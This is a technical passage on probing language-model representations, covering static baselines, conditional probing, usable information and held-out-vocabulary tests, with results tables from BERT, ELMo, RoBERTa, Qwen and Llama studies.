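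A baseline is also too weak if different words share a vector. If "cat" and "love" shared one in the invented text, the uncertainty left after the baseline would rise from 0.39 to 0.52 bits. A layer that resolved every case would then seem to add 0.52 bits of context information, although 0.13 of those bits would come from telling "cat" from "love". Words can share a vector in practice when a researcher represents a word split into pieces by its last piece. At layer 0, "walking" and "talking" might both get the vector for "ing", while deeper layers can mix in the first piece, so the gain would include information from the rest of the word.

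### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues describe static baselines as control functions. A control function c takes the hidden state R, recovers the word type from it, and returns that word's static vector. They define the gain as the extra information that the hidden state has about the label Y:

gain = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

The gain equals a conditional mutual information. The identity from the first section, with c(R) in place of the word, reads

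I(Y;R,c(R)) = I(Y;c(R)) + I(Y;R|c(R))

Since c(R) is computed from R, adding it to R provides nothing new, and the left-hand side is simply I(Y;R). Moving I(Y;c(R)) to the other side gives

I(Y;R|c(R)) = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = gain

If each word type has its own vector, c(R) identifies the word W, and the gain is I(Y;R|W), the context information. Unlike selectivity, the gain can't be negative or exceed H(Y|W), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the word is known.

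### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain, in bits, for multilingual BERT on part-of-speech tagging and dependency labeling, which means naming the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes of varying size, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its loss on the test set.

| Language | Training tokens | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText |
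|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
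| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

(The token counts are for part of speech. Those for dependency labeling are slightly lower.)

BERT outperforms fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the label's entropy. It outperforms fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, by at most about 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline does, and that part of speech is a poor task for studying context.

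The conclusion about part of speech seems right, but the percentages understate BERT's contribution because they divide the gain by all the uncertainty about the label, including the large share that the word alone removes. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText leaves. For English part of speech, it removes about 40%.

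The dependency baseline already contains some context, because the probe receives vectors for both the word and its head, and the sentence determines which word is the head. In "greed can blind love", knowing that "love" depends on "blind" makes "object" a likely label. BERT's gain over this baseline therefore measures only what it adds to that pair of words.

### Why estimated gains can be negative

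The true gain is never negative, yet six of the estimates for part of speech are. The reason is that the probes are imperfect, so each probe's loss includes a KL term as well as the true uncertainty. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

estimated gain = true gain − KL_R + KL_c

where KL_R belongs to the probe on the hidden states and KL_c to the probe on the static vectors. For Turkish, the estimate is −0.13 bits, so KL_R must exceed KL_c by at least that much. Pimentel and colleagues blame the finite training set. BERT's vectors may contain everything that fastText's do, but a probe has to learn how to extract it. The amount of data isn't the whole explanation, since the gain is positive in Marathi, with 2,997 training tokens, and negative in Finnish, with 162,584.

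Errors in the baseline probe inflate the estimate of how much context adds. Pimentel and colleagues also estimated H(Y|W), the uncertainty about the label once the word is known, directly by counting each word's labels in the annotated texts. They got 0.08 bits for Turkish and 0.26 for English. Context can't add more than H(Y|W), but the estimated gains over one-hot vectors are 0.52 bits for Turkish and 0.41 for English. The count-based estimates are too low, because a word that occurs once always looks unambiguous. Even so, much of the Turkish gain probably comes from test words that were missing from the training data. The one-hot probe labeled only 79% of Turkish tokens correctly, against 95% for fastText.

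### What a perfect probe would measure

More data and better probes would shrink both errors. But Pimentel and colleagues argue that with perfect probes, the gain would reveal nothing about BERT. If every hidden state is unique, it carries all the information in the sentence S. Then H(Y|R) = H(Y|S), and

gain = H(Y|W) − H(Y|S) = I(Y;S|W)

The formula no longer includes the model. It measures only how much a sentence reveals about the label of a word in it, which is a fact about the language. An untrained network would have the same gain, as long as its hidden states were all different. The same argument holds for a decoder-only model, with S as the text up to the current token.

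The argument is valid, but it assumes a probe that can compute anything. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They first choose a set V of predictors, called the predictive family, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best predictor in the family:

H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y|R) over all f in V

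Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the hidden state. The family V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For a numerical label and linear predictions with a fixed spread, usable information is proportional to R².

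Computation can't increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. It has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's representation does, yet a linear probe could predict very little from it. BERT's layers make the information easier for a probe to extract, and usable information measures that improvement.

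Suppose some complicated function could extract a label from a layer, but no linear probe can. In the perfect-probe argument, that shortfall is part of KL_R and makes the estimate wrong, but for usable information with linear probes, it is part of the quantity being measured. The only remaining error is then the gap between the trained probe and the best linear probe. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error that shrinks with more data and is tighter for simpler families of probes.

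Pimentel and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attempt to define ease of extraction, but they named Xu and colleagues in a footnote as a possible exception. Xu and colleagues' definition seems to answer the objection, but under it a layer no longer has a single amount of information about a concept, because the amount depends on the choice of V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same framework to compare representations, including a version that conditions on a further variable.

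### Why subtraction can fail

In practice, researchers estimate the gain by training one probe on the layer and one on the static vector B, then subtracting. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing:

baselined performance = Perf(R) − Perf(B)

Perf can be accuracy, or the loss with its sign reversed. Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing instead:

conditional performance = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

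The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the two probes' inputs the same length. Both probes receive the static vector, so the layer doesn't need to encode the information about the word that this vector already supplies. If the probes are scored by loss, the difference between their scores estimates the conditional usable information I_V(R→Y|B).

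The two methods agree for mutual information when R determines B. They can differ widely when the probe can't recover the word from the layer. The first section described a layer that marks each token as "verb" or "not a verb" and keeps nothing else. These are the best possible results for it on the invented text:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Static vector | 82% | 0.39 bits |
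| Layer | 62% | 0.78 bits |
| Both | 100% | 0 bits |
| Baselined performance | −20 points | −0.39 bits |
| Conditional performance | +18 points | +0.39 bits |

Conditional probing shows that the layer supplies all the information about the label that the word leaves open, even though baselined probing suggests that the layer is less useful than the static vector. A linear probe is enough to combine the two. It uses the static vector to choose a label if the token isn't a verb, and the mark from the layer to raise or lower the score for "verb".

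Conditional performance minus baselined performance is Perf([B; R]) − Perf(R), which measures how much the static vector adds when the probe already has the layer. Here the difference is 0.78 bits, because the layer no longer encodes the word at all.

### ELMo and RoBERTa again

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo and RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, using linear probes on English text. They used layer 0 as the baseline. The ELMo results are in bits.

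| Task | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With the 17 coarse tags, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.04 bits under baselined probing and by 0.02 under conditional probing. Giving the probe the static embedding improves the result by 0.04 bits on layer 2 and by 0.02 on layer 1. So about half of layer 1's lead came from information about the word that is harder to read from layer 2. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity accounted for some of layer 1's advantage.

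The remaining lead of 0.02 bits isn't much larger than the likely error. On sentiment at layer 1, the conditional figure is lower than the baselined one. The best linear probes could never produce this result, because a probe given both vectors can ignore the static one. Errors of around 0.01 bits therefore seem possible. The lead of 0.13 bits on dependency labels is more convincing.

RoBERTa-base has twelve layers above its embeddings, so it shows trends across layers more clearly. For both sets of part-of-speech tags, baselined probing suggests that the information decays in later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available at layer 0 decays, while the rest persists much deeper into the network. For dependency labels, conditioning makes the results more similar across layers. For named entities and sentiment, it doesn't change the trend.

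### How the probe shapes the result

The result of conditional probing still depends on the family of probes. Suppose a layer stores one digit, which is 1 when "run" is a verb or "love" is a noun, and 0 otherwise. Together with the word, the digit determines every label in the invented text, so the conditional mutual information is the full 0.39 bits. But when the digit is 1, a linear probe must change the score for "verb" by the same amount for both words. This helps with one word and hurts with the other, so the conditional performance would be almost zero. An MLP could recover all 0.39 bits.

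Something similar happens in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the moves of a board game in which players flip each other's discs. *How High Is 0.6?* applies conditional probing to this model, with a baseline that records who placed a disc on each square and when, but not the later flips. When linear probes labeled each square "black", "white" or "empty", adding the model's hidden states lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, adding them raised accuracy by 18 points. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the difference lies mainly in the form of the information, and a gain of zero from a linear probe does not show that a layer lacks it.

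A gain over input embeddings doesn't prove that a layer holds context information, because the layer may only have made the classes easier to separate. One-hot vectors avoid this problem for words in the training data, since a linear probe can store a label for each word, but they are useless for new words. A gain over both baselines would be better evidence than a gain over either one.

A more powerful probe creates a different problem if it reads more than one position. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tried to predict how strongly an audiobook narrator would stress each word. They derived labels with three levels of emphasis from the recordings. They then trained two kinds of probe on Qwen3.8 27B, a current open-weight model: a linear probe that reads a single position, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that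 reads the vectors of the whole sentence in both directions. The table gives accuracy.

| Vectors | Linear probe | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one per word type | not reported | 66.6% |
| Layer 0 | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| Best layer | 66.7% | 67.8% |

A lookup baseline scores 62.0%. The best layer beats layer 0 by 3.8 points with the linear probe, but by only 1.3 points with the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM combines information across words itself, so it scores well even with random vectors. Using static vectors therefore excludes context only if the probe sees only the word's own position. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis rightly base their claims about the model on the linear probe.

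Their 3.8 points may be partly an artefact of word splitting, because they represented each word by its last piece. On the other hand, the figure from a single copy of the sentence understates how much the whole sentence can contribute, because Qwen is a decoder-only model and represents each word using only that word and the ones before it. When they gave such models each sentence twice and read the second copy, which made the later words available too, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

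### Running the model on the word alone

The input embedding hasn't passed through any of the model's layers, so a fairer comparison might run the word through the same layers without its sentence. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* with BERT and Sheared-Llama, a decoder-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained small MLP probes on the last layer, once with the full sentence as the model's input and once with only the word.

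Two of the tasks were to classify verbs by telicity and duration. Telicity is whether a verb describes something with a natural endpoint, as "drank" does in "she drank a glass of water" but not in "she drank water". Duration is whether it describes an ongoing activity or a state. The other tasks were to predict people's ratings of how concrete a word is and how strongly it relates to senses such as vision and hearing. Each pair gives the result with the sentence first, then the result for the word alone.

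| Property | Measure | BERT Base | Sheared-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telicity | Accuracy | 82.9 / 74.8 | 82.4 / 75.3 |
| Duration | Accuracy | 91.7 / 83.0 | 90.7 / 83.6 |
| Concreteness | Correlation | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Sensory ratings | Correlation | 0.67 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.59 |

(Sheared-Llama's correlation of 0.82 for concreteness may be a copying error. It matches BERT Large's to four decimal places, although the two models' prediction errors differ.)

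The word alone accounts for most of the performance on these tasks, although context clearly helps and Feng and colleagues conclude that it is crucial. On telicity, probes trained on random labels scored about 51%. Probes trained on Sheared-Llama's hidden states for isolated verbs scored 24 points higher, and adding the sentence raised the score by another 7.

The hidden state of an isolated word has one advantage over its input embedding as a baseline. If the layers rearrange word representations so that a probe can classify them more easily, they can do so for an isolated word too, so this effect no longer counts toward the gain over the baseline. But a single word is an unusual input for a model trained on running text. If its hidden state is abnormal for that reason, the baseline will be too weak and context will seem to matter more than it does.

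In another experiment, Feng and colleagues probed five-word sentences for whether the subject was animate. In Sheared-Llama, a probe on the subject's own hidden state was right 100% of the time with or without the rest of the sentence. Context could not improve on that, so they also probed the other words. At the verb, the probe was right 99.4% of the time with the full sentence and 49.1% with the verb alone. At the first word, which comes before the subject, accuracy was only 54.7% even with the full sentence, because Sheared-Llama had not yet processed the subject. Accuracy at the same position was 94.2% in BERT Base, an encoder.

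The verb's hidden state must contain information from elsewhere in the sentence. But animacy is a property of the subject noun, so a model could pass the test by merely copying that noun into the verb's position. The result is therefore only weak evidence of composition.

### Adding more than the word

Conditional probing has the same limit when the baseline contains only the word, since a layer could get a positive score just by recording the previous word. One remedy is to add simple cues like this to the baseline, for example the static vectors of neighbouring words, and measure what the layer adds beyond them.

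In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) strengthened their baseline in this way, though with cues other than words. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that calls software tools. A later call often depends on an earlier one, as when the agent looks up a customer and then uses the returned ID to find an order. They used a linear probe on the hidden states at two calls to predict whether the second depended on the first.

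The order of the calls alone predicts much of this. A baseline with five numbers describing the calls' positions had an AUROC of 0.792, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.869, a gain of 0.078. When Sun and Kazakov added the names of the tools to the baseline, its AUROC rose to 0.823 and the gain from the hidden states shrank to 0.041, so nearly half of the original gain overlapped with information in the tool names.

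They also replaced the model with an untrained copy, and adding its hidden states lowered the AUROC by 0.053. The best linear probe could have given these states zero weight, so the drop is again due to estimation error. The probe had only 1,129 pairs of calls to learn from, with 10,240 numbers for each pair. The trained model's hidden states probably add a similar error, in which case the gain of 0.078 is an underestimate.

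For labels that apply to a whole text, the baseline can be a classifier that counts words and letter sequences. *How High Is 0.6?* compares such classifiers with published probes of Llama 2 models. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate at predicting a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations. The text classifiers reached 92% to 98% without a language model. But probes trained on statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate at judging whether translations from Spanish were true, while the text classifier fell to chance.

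*How High Is 0.6?* also argues for reporting a ceiling, meaning the best score possible with the full input. The gap between baseline and ceiling limits what any layer can add, as H(Y|W) did in the invented text. One test used small transformers that estimate an average effect from the results of several studies. When the studies became noisier, the conditional gain for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31 in R², but the gap between baseline and ceiling also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model's hidden states therefore supplied about 95% of the available improvement both times, although the gain alone would suggest that the model had lost almost half of what it encoded. Layers tested on the same data share the same gap, so this matters mainly when comparing datasets or languages.

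## Testing a probe on words it was not trained on

In a held-out-vocabulary split, the test data contains only word types that are absent from the probe's training examples, so the probe cannot have memorized their labels. Unlike control tasks and static baselines, the split keeps the real labels and the layer's own vectors. A good score shows that the probe has learned a rule that generalizes to other words, but that rule may still depend on the word alone.

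### Lexical memorization

Testing on unseen words predates most work on probes. Around 2015, researchers were training classifiers on the static embeddings of word pairs to detect hypernymy, the relation between a word and a more general one, such as "dog" and "animal". In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy and colleagues (2015) found that these classifiers mostly learned which words are typical hypernyms. If the training data include "dog–animal", "cat–animal" and "cow–animal", a classifier can learn to accept any pair ending in "animal", even "chair–animal". Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorization and proposed using training and test pairs with no words in common.

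*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) compared this lexical split with a random one. It scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts. The best classifier based on embeddings fell from 0.746 on the random split to 0.637 on the lexical split. The paper's own system, which also used the phrases that connect the two words in text, fell from 0.901 to 0.700.

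Memorization explains only part of the drop. A lexical split has to discard every pair whose two words fall on different sides of the split, which left 20,335 training pairs instead of 49,475. The score also fell, from 0.761 to 0.660, for a version of the system that used only the connecting phrases, with placeholders for the two words. Shwartz and colleagues attribute their system's lower performance to over-generalization. It learned specific patterns on the random split, such as "X is Y published", which suits magazines, but on the lexical split it learned only "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem".

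A classifier can also do well on new words without learning the intended relation. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on the difference between two words' vectors. One classifier meant to match verbs with their own past tenses also accepted "turn–took", so it had learned what kind of word belongs in each position, not how the two words are related. When the training and test sets shared no words, precision fell quickly as the researchers added random pairs to the test set. Precision fell much less when the training data included deliberately mismatched pairs, but the classifiers then missed more of the correct pairs.

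### Splitting a French vocabulary in half

*The Lazy Encoder* (Bisazza and Tump, 2018) used a vocabulary split to probe recurrent networks that translated French into Italian, German or English. The probes predicted the gender and number of nouns and adjectives and the tense of verbs. The networks are obsolete, but the experiment still shows why the split is needed.

Before splitting the vocabulary, they gave a random half of the words one label and the rest another, then trained probes to predict these arbitrary labels from static embeddings. On new sentences containing the same words, a linear probe was right 86% of the time and a non-linear one 98%. This was in effect what Hewitt and Liang named a control task a year later.

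Bisazza and Tump then divided the 30,000 words into two sets of 15,000. They trained the probes on tokens from one set, tested them on tokens from the other, and averaged the results over five random divisions. Probes trained on static embeddings did no better than always guessing the most common label, even for frequent words, while probes trained on the network's final layer did clearly better on all three features. Bisazza and Tump conclude that the network represents these features in context rather than as properties of words.

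The dataset excluded every word with an ambiguous label, so the word type always determined the label and H(Y|W) was zero. By the definition used so far, the final layer could contain no contextual information about the label. But the probe had no labels for the test words, so context could still help it. In "la pomme est petite" ("the apple is small"), the article and the adjective are feminine. If the hidden state at "pomme" includes traces of them, a probe can infer the gender of a noun it has no label for, while someone who already knew the noun's gender would learn nothing about it from those traces. A vocabulary split can therefore reveal that a layer mixes in information from neighbouring words even where the conditional measure is zero.

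However, the comparison doesn't prove that this happened, because the recurrent layers may only have made gender easier to read from the noun's own vector. Running each noun through the network without its sentence would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

### Comparing seen and unseen words fairly

A researcher could also keep the ordinary test sentences and compare the probe's accuracy on words that did and didn't occur in training. But the words missing from training are mostly rare, and the others are mostly common, so any difference might come from frequency. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* gives a procedure that avoids this:

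1. Randomly divide the training sentences into two halves, "seen" and "unseen".
2. Train the probe on the seen half only.
3. Run the probe on the test sentences.
4. Collect the words that occur in the seen half but not in the unseen half. These are the seen words.
5. Collect the words that occur in the unseen half but not in the seen half. These are the unseen words.
6. Compute the probe's test accuracy separately for the two groups, ignoring all other words.

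The difference between the two accuracies measures memorization. Each sentence goes into one of the two halves at random, so a word of any given frequency is equally likely to end up in either group. Repeating the split and averaging the results makes the estimate more stable.

The study applied this procedure to a transformer that translated Czech into English. The probes predicted parts of speech from either the static embeddings or the output of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the Czech sentence. The table gives accuracy on seen words, then on unseen words, averaged over ten divisions.

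| Training sentences | Static, linear | Static, MLP | Encoder output, linear | Encoder output, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5 / 74.3 | 98.5 / 76.6 | 90.5 / 87.3 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.0 / 82.8 | 97.7 / 89.8 | 94.7 / 93.9 | 96.8 / 94.9 |
| 30,000 | 93.5 / 88.0 | 98.4 / 94.2 | 95.8 / 95.9 | 97.7 / 96.1 |

With 50 training sentences, the linear probe on static embeddings is 24.1 points more accurate on seen words than on unseen words. With 30,000, the gap is 5.4 points (both gaps were computed before rounding). The gap narrows partly because accuracy on unseen words rises, as the probe has more examples from which to learn a general rule. Accuracy on seen words also falls, probably because a linear probe can't store a separate label for so many words.

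With the largest training set, a linear probe on the encoder's output scores about the same on seen words (95.8%) as on unseen ones (95.9%), while the MLP still scores 1.6 points higher on seen words. This gap shows how much a probe gained from memorizing real labels, whereas selectivity shows only how well it can memorize random ones.

However, the procedure measures this almost entirely on rare words. A word that occurs in k training sentences has a probability of about (1/2)^k of falling entirely in the seen half, and the same probability for the unseen half. For each half, that is 1 in 8 for a word in three sentences and about 1 in 1,000 for a word in ten. Very common words never fall entirely in either half. The study defends the emphasis on rare words by arguing that generalizing is most useful to a model for those words, and that the model probably handles the most common words as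 special cases.

That may be true, but testing on rare words removes most of the words whose labels depend on the sentence. Most ambiguous English words are common. If Czech is similar, such a test provides little evidence about how the encoder resolves ambiguity.

### What success on new words rules out

The MLP on static embeddings scores 94.2% on unseen words. It can't have memorized labels for those words or used context, which static embeddings don't contain, so it must have used similarities between embeddings. The translation model had already learned an embedding for each of these words from its own training text, so they were new only to the probe.

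High accuracy on new words rules out memorization of those words, but the probe could still be relying on lexical information. Using the encoder's output instead of static embeddings raises an MLP probe's accuracy on unseen words by only 1.9 points, to 96.1%. A linear probe gains 7.9 points, from 88.0% to 95.9%. Much of that larger gain probably comes from the encoder making the parts of speech easier to separate, since an MLP can already extract most of the same information from the static embeddings.

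On words it was trained on, the MLP does slightly better with static embeddings (98.4%) than with the encoder's output (97.7%). The encoder's apparent benefit can therefore depend on whether the probe was trained on the words used to test it.

A held-out word can still provide evidence that a probe uses context if the word's label varies. In the invented text of 100 tokens, "run" was a verb 12 times and a noun 8 times. Suppose the researcher excludes "run" from the probe's training data. A probe on static embeddings receives the same vector for all 20 tokens, so it must give them all the same label and can get at most 12 right. A probe on a deeper layer that gets 18 right must have used context.

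The same calculation works for any test set. The researcher gives each test word its most frequent label in the test data and counts how many tokens this gets right. No probe that uses the word alone can do better. Most rare Czech words probably have only one part of speech, so this limit must be close to 100%, and even 95.9% doesn't exceed it. Bisazza and Tump removed all ambiguous words, so their limit is exactly 100%.

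### How information leaks across a split

A word can be missing from the training data while much of the information about it remains.

Shared subwords are the most obvious problem for current models. If "walking" and "talking" share a vector at layer 0 because both end in the piece "ing", keeping "talking" out of training doesn't stop the probe from using the label it learned for "ing". Holding out every word with a given last piece would prevent this. The Czech study avoided the problem by using a model that treated every word as a single unit, and it leaves researchers to decide whether memorizing pieces matters for their language.

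Inflected forms of the same word cause a similar problem. If a probe predicts whether a word refers to something concrete, training it on "hammer" nearly reveals the label for "hammers". In that case, all forms of a word belong on the same side of the train-test split. The risk is smaller when the probe predicts singular or plural, because the two forms have different labels, but the probe may still use the shared ending "s" to classify other plurals.

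Phrases can share words too. Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023), in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, trained a probe to decide whether a sentence uses an expression like "blow the whistle" idiomatically or literally. Their data had 28 expressions, many of which shared a verb with another, such as "make a face" and "make a scene". They tested the probe on the seven expressions whose verbs occurred in no other expression. The AUROC was 0.749 with GloVe, a set of static vectors, and 0.841 with BERT. When they held out seven expressions at random, so that training and test expressions could share verbs, the figures rose to 0.772 and 0.852. The shared verbs may have helped a little, or the first seven expressions may have been harder.

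Klubička and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, so even the GloVe probe had information about the surrounding words, though not their order. Its success on new idioms is further evidence that a probe can generalize without a contextual model, but unlike in the Czech study, the surrounding words could be part of the explanation.

Information about the test words can also leak through the words around them. Bisazza and Tump excluded the test words' own positions from training but left those words in the training sentences. If "petite" was a test word, the probe never trained on its hidden state, but it may have trained on the hidden state at "pomme" in "la pomme est petite", which was labelled "feminine" and could contain traces of "petite". The probe might then have learned to associate "petite" with that label. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural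 Networks Probing* raises this concern in general terms and avoids the problem by keeping the unseen words out of the probe's training sentences. Nobody has shown how much the leak affected the French results, but it could have helped only the probes on the recurrent layer, since static embeddings contain no traces of neighbouring words.

Tuning a probe's settings can reintroduce memorization. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that when the validation data share words with the training data, tuning favours settings that help the classifier memorize, and it then does worse on new words. They therefore gave the validation set a separate vocabulary.

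Picking the layer with the highest test score can also overstate accuracy, because scores vary by chance. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by dividing the words being asked about into three groups and testing on each in turn, using the layer that did best on the other two. Taking the highest test score instead would have raised a task's average accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019.

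The study also no longer started each probe from the previous group's solution, which came from training data that included the words now being tested. For a logistic regression, the starting point matters only if training stops before reaching the best solution. In practice, the revised method changed accuracy very little, lowering it by at most 0.021 on any task compared with an earlier version that also chose layers differently.

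### Removing repeated items from edge-probing tests

In edge probing, a probe receives the vectors for a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases and predicts a label, such as a part of speech or the grammatical relation between two words. Untrained networks often do surprisingly well on these tasks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) suspected that repeated items were the reason and examined 17 datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*.

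One paper reports that a probe could answer 98.06% of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, by memorization alone. The share was 97.11% for the Penn Treebank, but only 3.35% for a dataset about relations between pairs of nouns.

They define these items as ones that occur in the training data with only one label. That definition can't be right for the Penn Treebank, because ambiguous words account for more than half of its tokens. 97.11% is almost exactly the share of known words that *TnT* found in a Penn Treebank test set, so the filter probably removed nearly every word that occurred in training. If so, the remaining items form something close to a held-out-vocabulary test.

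Ray Choudhury and Kalra compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies with random parameters. The table shows the linear probe's accuracy on BERT, then on its random copy. They report the filtered accuracies and the relative drops, which together give the original accuracies.

| Task and dataset | All test items | Repeated items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English Web Treebank | 94.4 / 63.5 | 79.7 / 25.9 |
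| Named entities, CoNLL 2003 | 96.8 / 82.8 | 88.0 / 54.3 |
| Dependency label, Penn Treebank | 86.6 / 52.6 | 78.6 / 33.6 |
| Whether two words are linked, Penn Treebank | 68.9 / 66.3 | 64.5 / 63.1 |

Removing the repeated items widens BERT's lead over the random copy from 31 points to 54 on part of speech. The probe on the random copy had relied heavily on memorization, while the probe on BERT could label many new items correctly. The filter makes little difference when the task is to predict whether two words are linked, and BERT is barely ahead. An MLP probe on the filtered items did show a larger gap, though, scoring 86.7% on BERT and 80.1% on the random copy.

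These results show that BERT's training produced something that generalizes to new words, but not necessarily context information, because the random copy also lacks trained input embeddings. BERT's own layer 0 would be a better baseline. In the Czech study, static embeddings alone gave 94.2% accuracy on unseen words, so they might account for much of BERT's lead here too.

For tasks with two words or phrases, the filter removes repeated pairs but not new pairs of familiar words. A probe that has learned that "the" is nearly always a determiner can label the relation between "the" and a noun even if that pair was not in its training data. Levy and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in hypernym classifiers. Only splitting the training and test data by individual words would remove it.

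Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that codelength, Voita and Titov's measure, may be unnecessary on large datasets. They approximate the description length of a simple probe as (p/2) log n, where p is its number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. This length is the same for every representation, so only the probe's fit to the labels would distinguish BERT from its random copy. The argument is reasonable for linear probes of a fixed size, but it doesn't apply to MLPs. When Voita and Titov let their method remove unneeded units, the probe for random labels kept several times as many units as the probe for real labels, so a probe's description length can depend heavily on the task.

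### New words in new sentences

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used held-out words to study how models put subwords back together. They split words that a model normally reads as a single token, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They compared the hidden state at the last piece with the one for the intact word, both taken two layers before the end of the network. The closer the two states are in direction, the better the model has reconstructed the word. In Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, the similarity was 0.91 for "po|or" but 0.48 for "err|or".

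They wanted to know whether an early layer already indicates if the reconstruction will succeed. They labelled the 20% of split words with the highest similarity as successes and the 20% with the lowest as failures, and left out the rest. Their probe subtracts the average hidden state of the failures from that of the successes to get a single direction, then scores each word by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

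When words were shown without a sentence, the layer 2 probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on words it was not trained on. To test whether the same direction works in natural text, Busigin and Pinter put 80% of the vocabulary in the training set and 20% in the test set, "to avoid lexical leakage". They computed the direction from isolated training words and applied it to the test words inside Wikipedia sentences, where the AUROC was 0.91. With shuffled labels, their probes scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about chance.

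This test is demanding because both the words and their surroundings are new to the probe, so memorizing whole words can't explain the result. But the probe may have seen pieces of those words in training. "Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", and if words ending in a particular piece usually succeed or usually fail, the probe could predict the outcome from that piece. For other experiments, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs like "po|or" and "err|or", which have the same last piece but different outcomes. Testing the probe on these pairs would show how much it depends on the last piece alone.

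In deeper layers, the direction computed from isolated words works less well in sentences. In some of the 12 models Busigin and Pinter tested, its AUROC falls below 0.7. Probes trained on words in sentences still do well in those layers, so the information is still there. Busigin and Pinter explain that the hidden state contains more information about the rest of the sentence by then, which changes how it represents the outcome. A probe can therefore fail on new words for reasons other than memorization, especially when the test data differ from the training data in more than vocabulary.

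### Invented words

Holding a word out of the probe's training doesn't remove what the language model itself has learned about the word. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to remove that knowledge too by using invented words. They named their test after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

One experiment trained probes on normal sentences, then tested whether they could recover which words are grammatically linked in sentences containing invented words. The invented words looked like plausible English, and adding regular English endings to them gave 1,361 word types. These replaced words of the same grammatical type in real test sentences, so each sentence kept its structure but lost much of its meaning. The experiment used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019.

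One probe predicted the links directly, and its score was the percentage of links it got right, ignoring their direction. On the invented words, the three models' scores fell by an average of 15.4 points. All three still did better than the baselines, which included fastText vectors combined with information about each word's position. BERT scored 20.4 points higher than that baseline.

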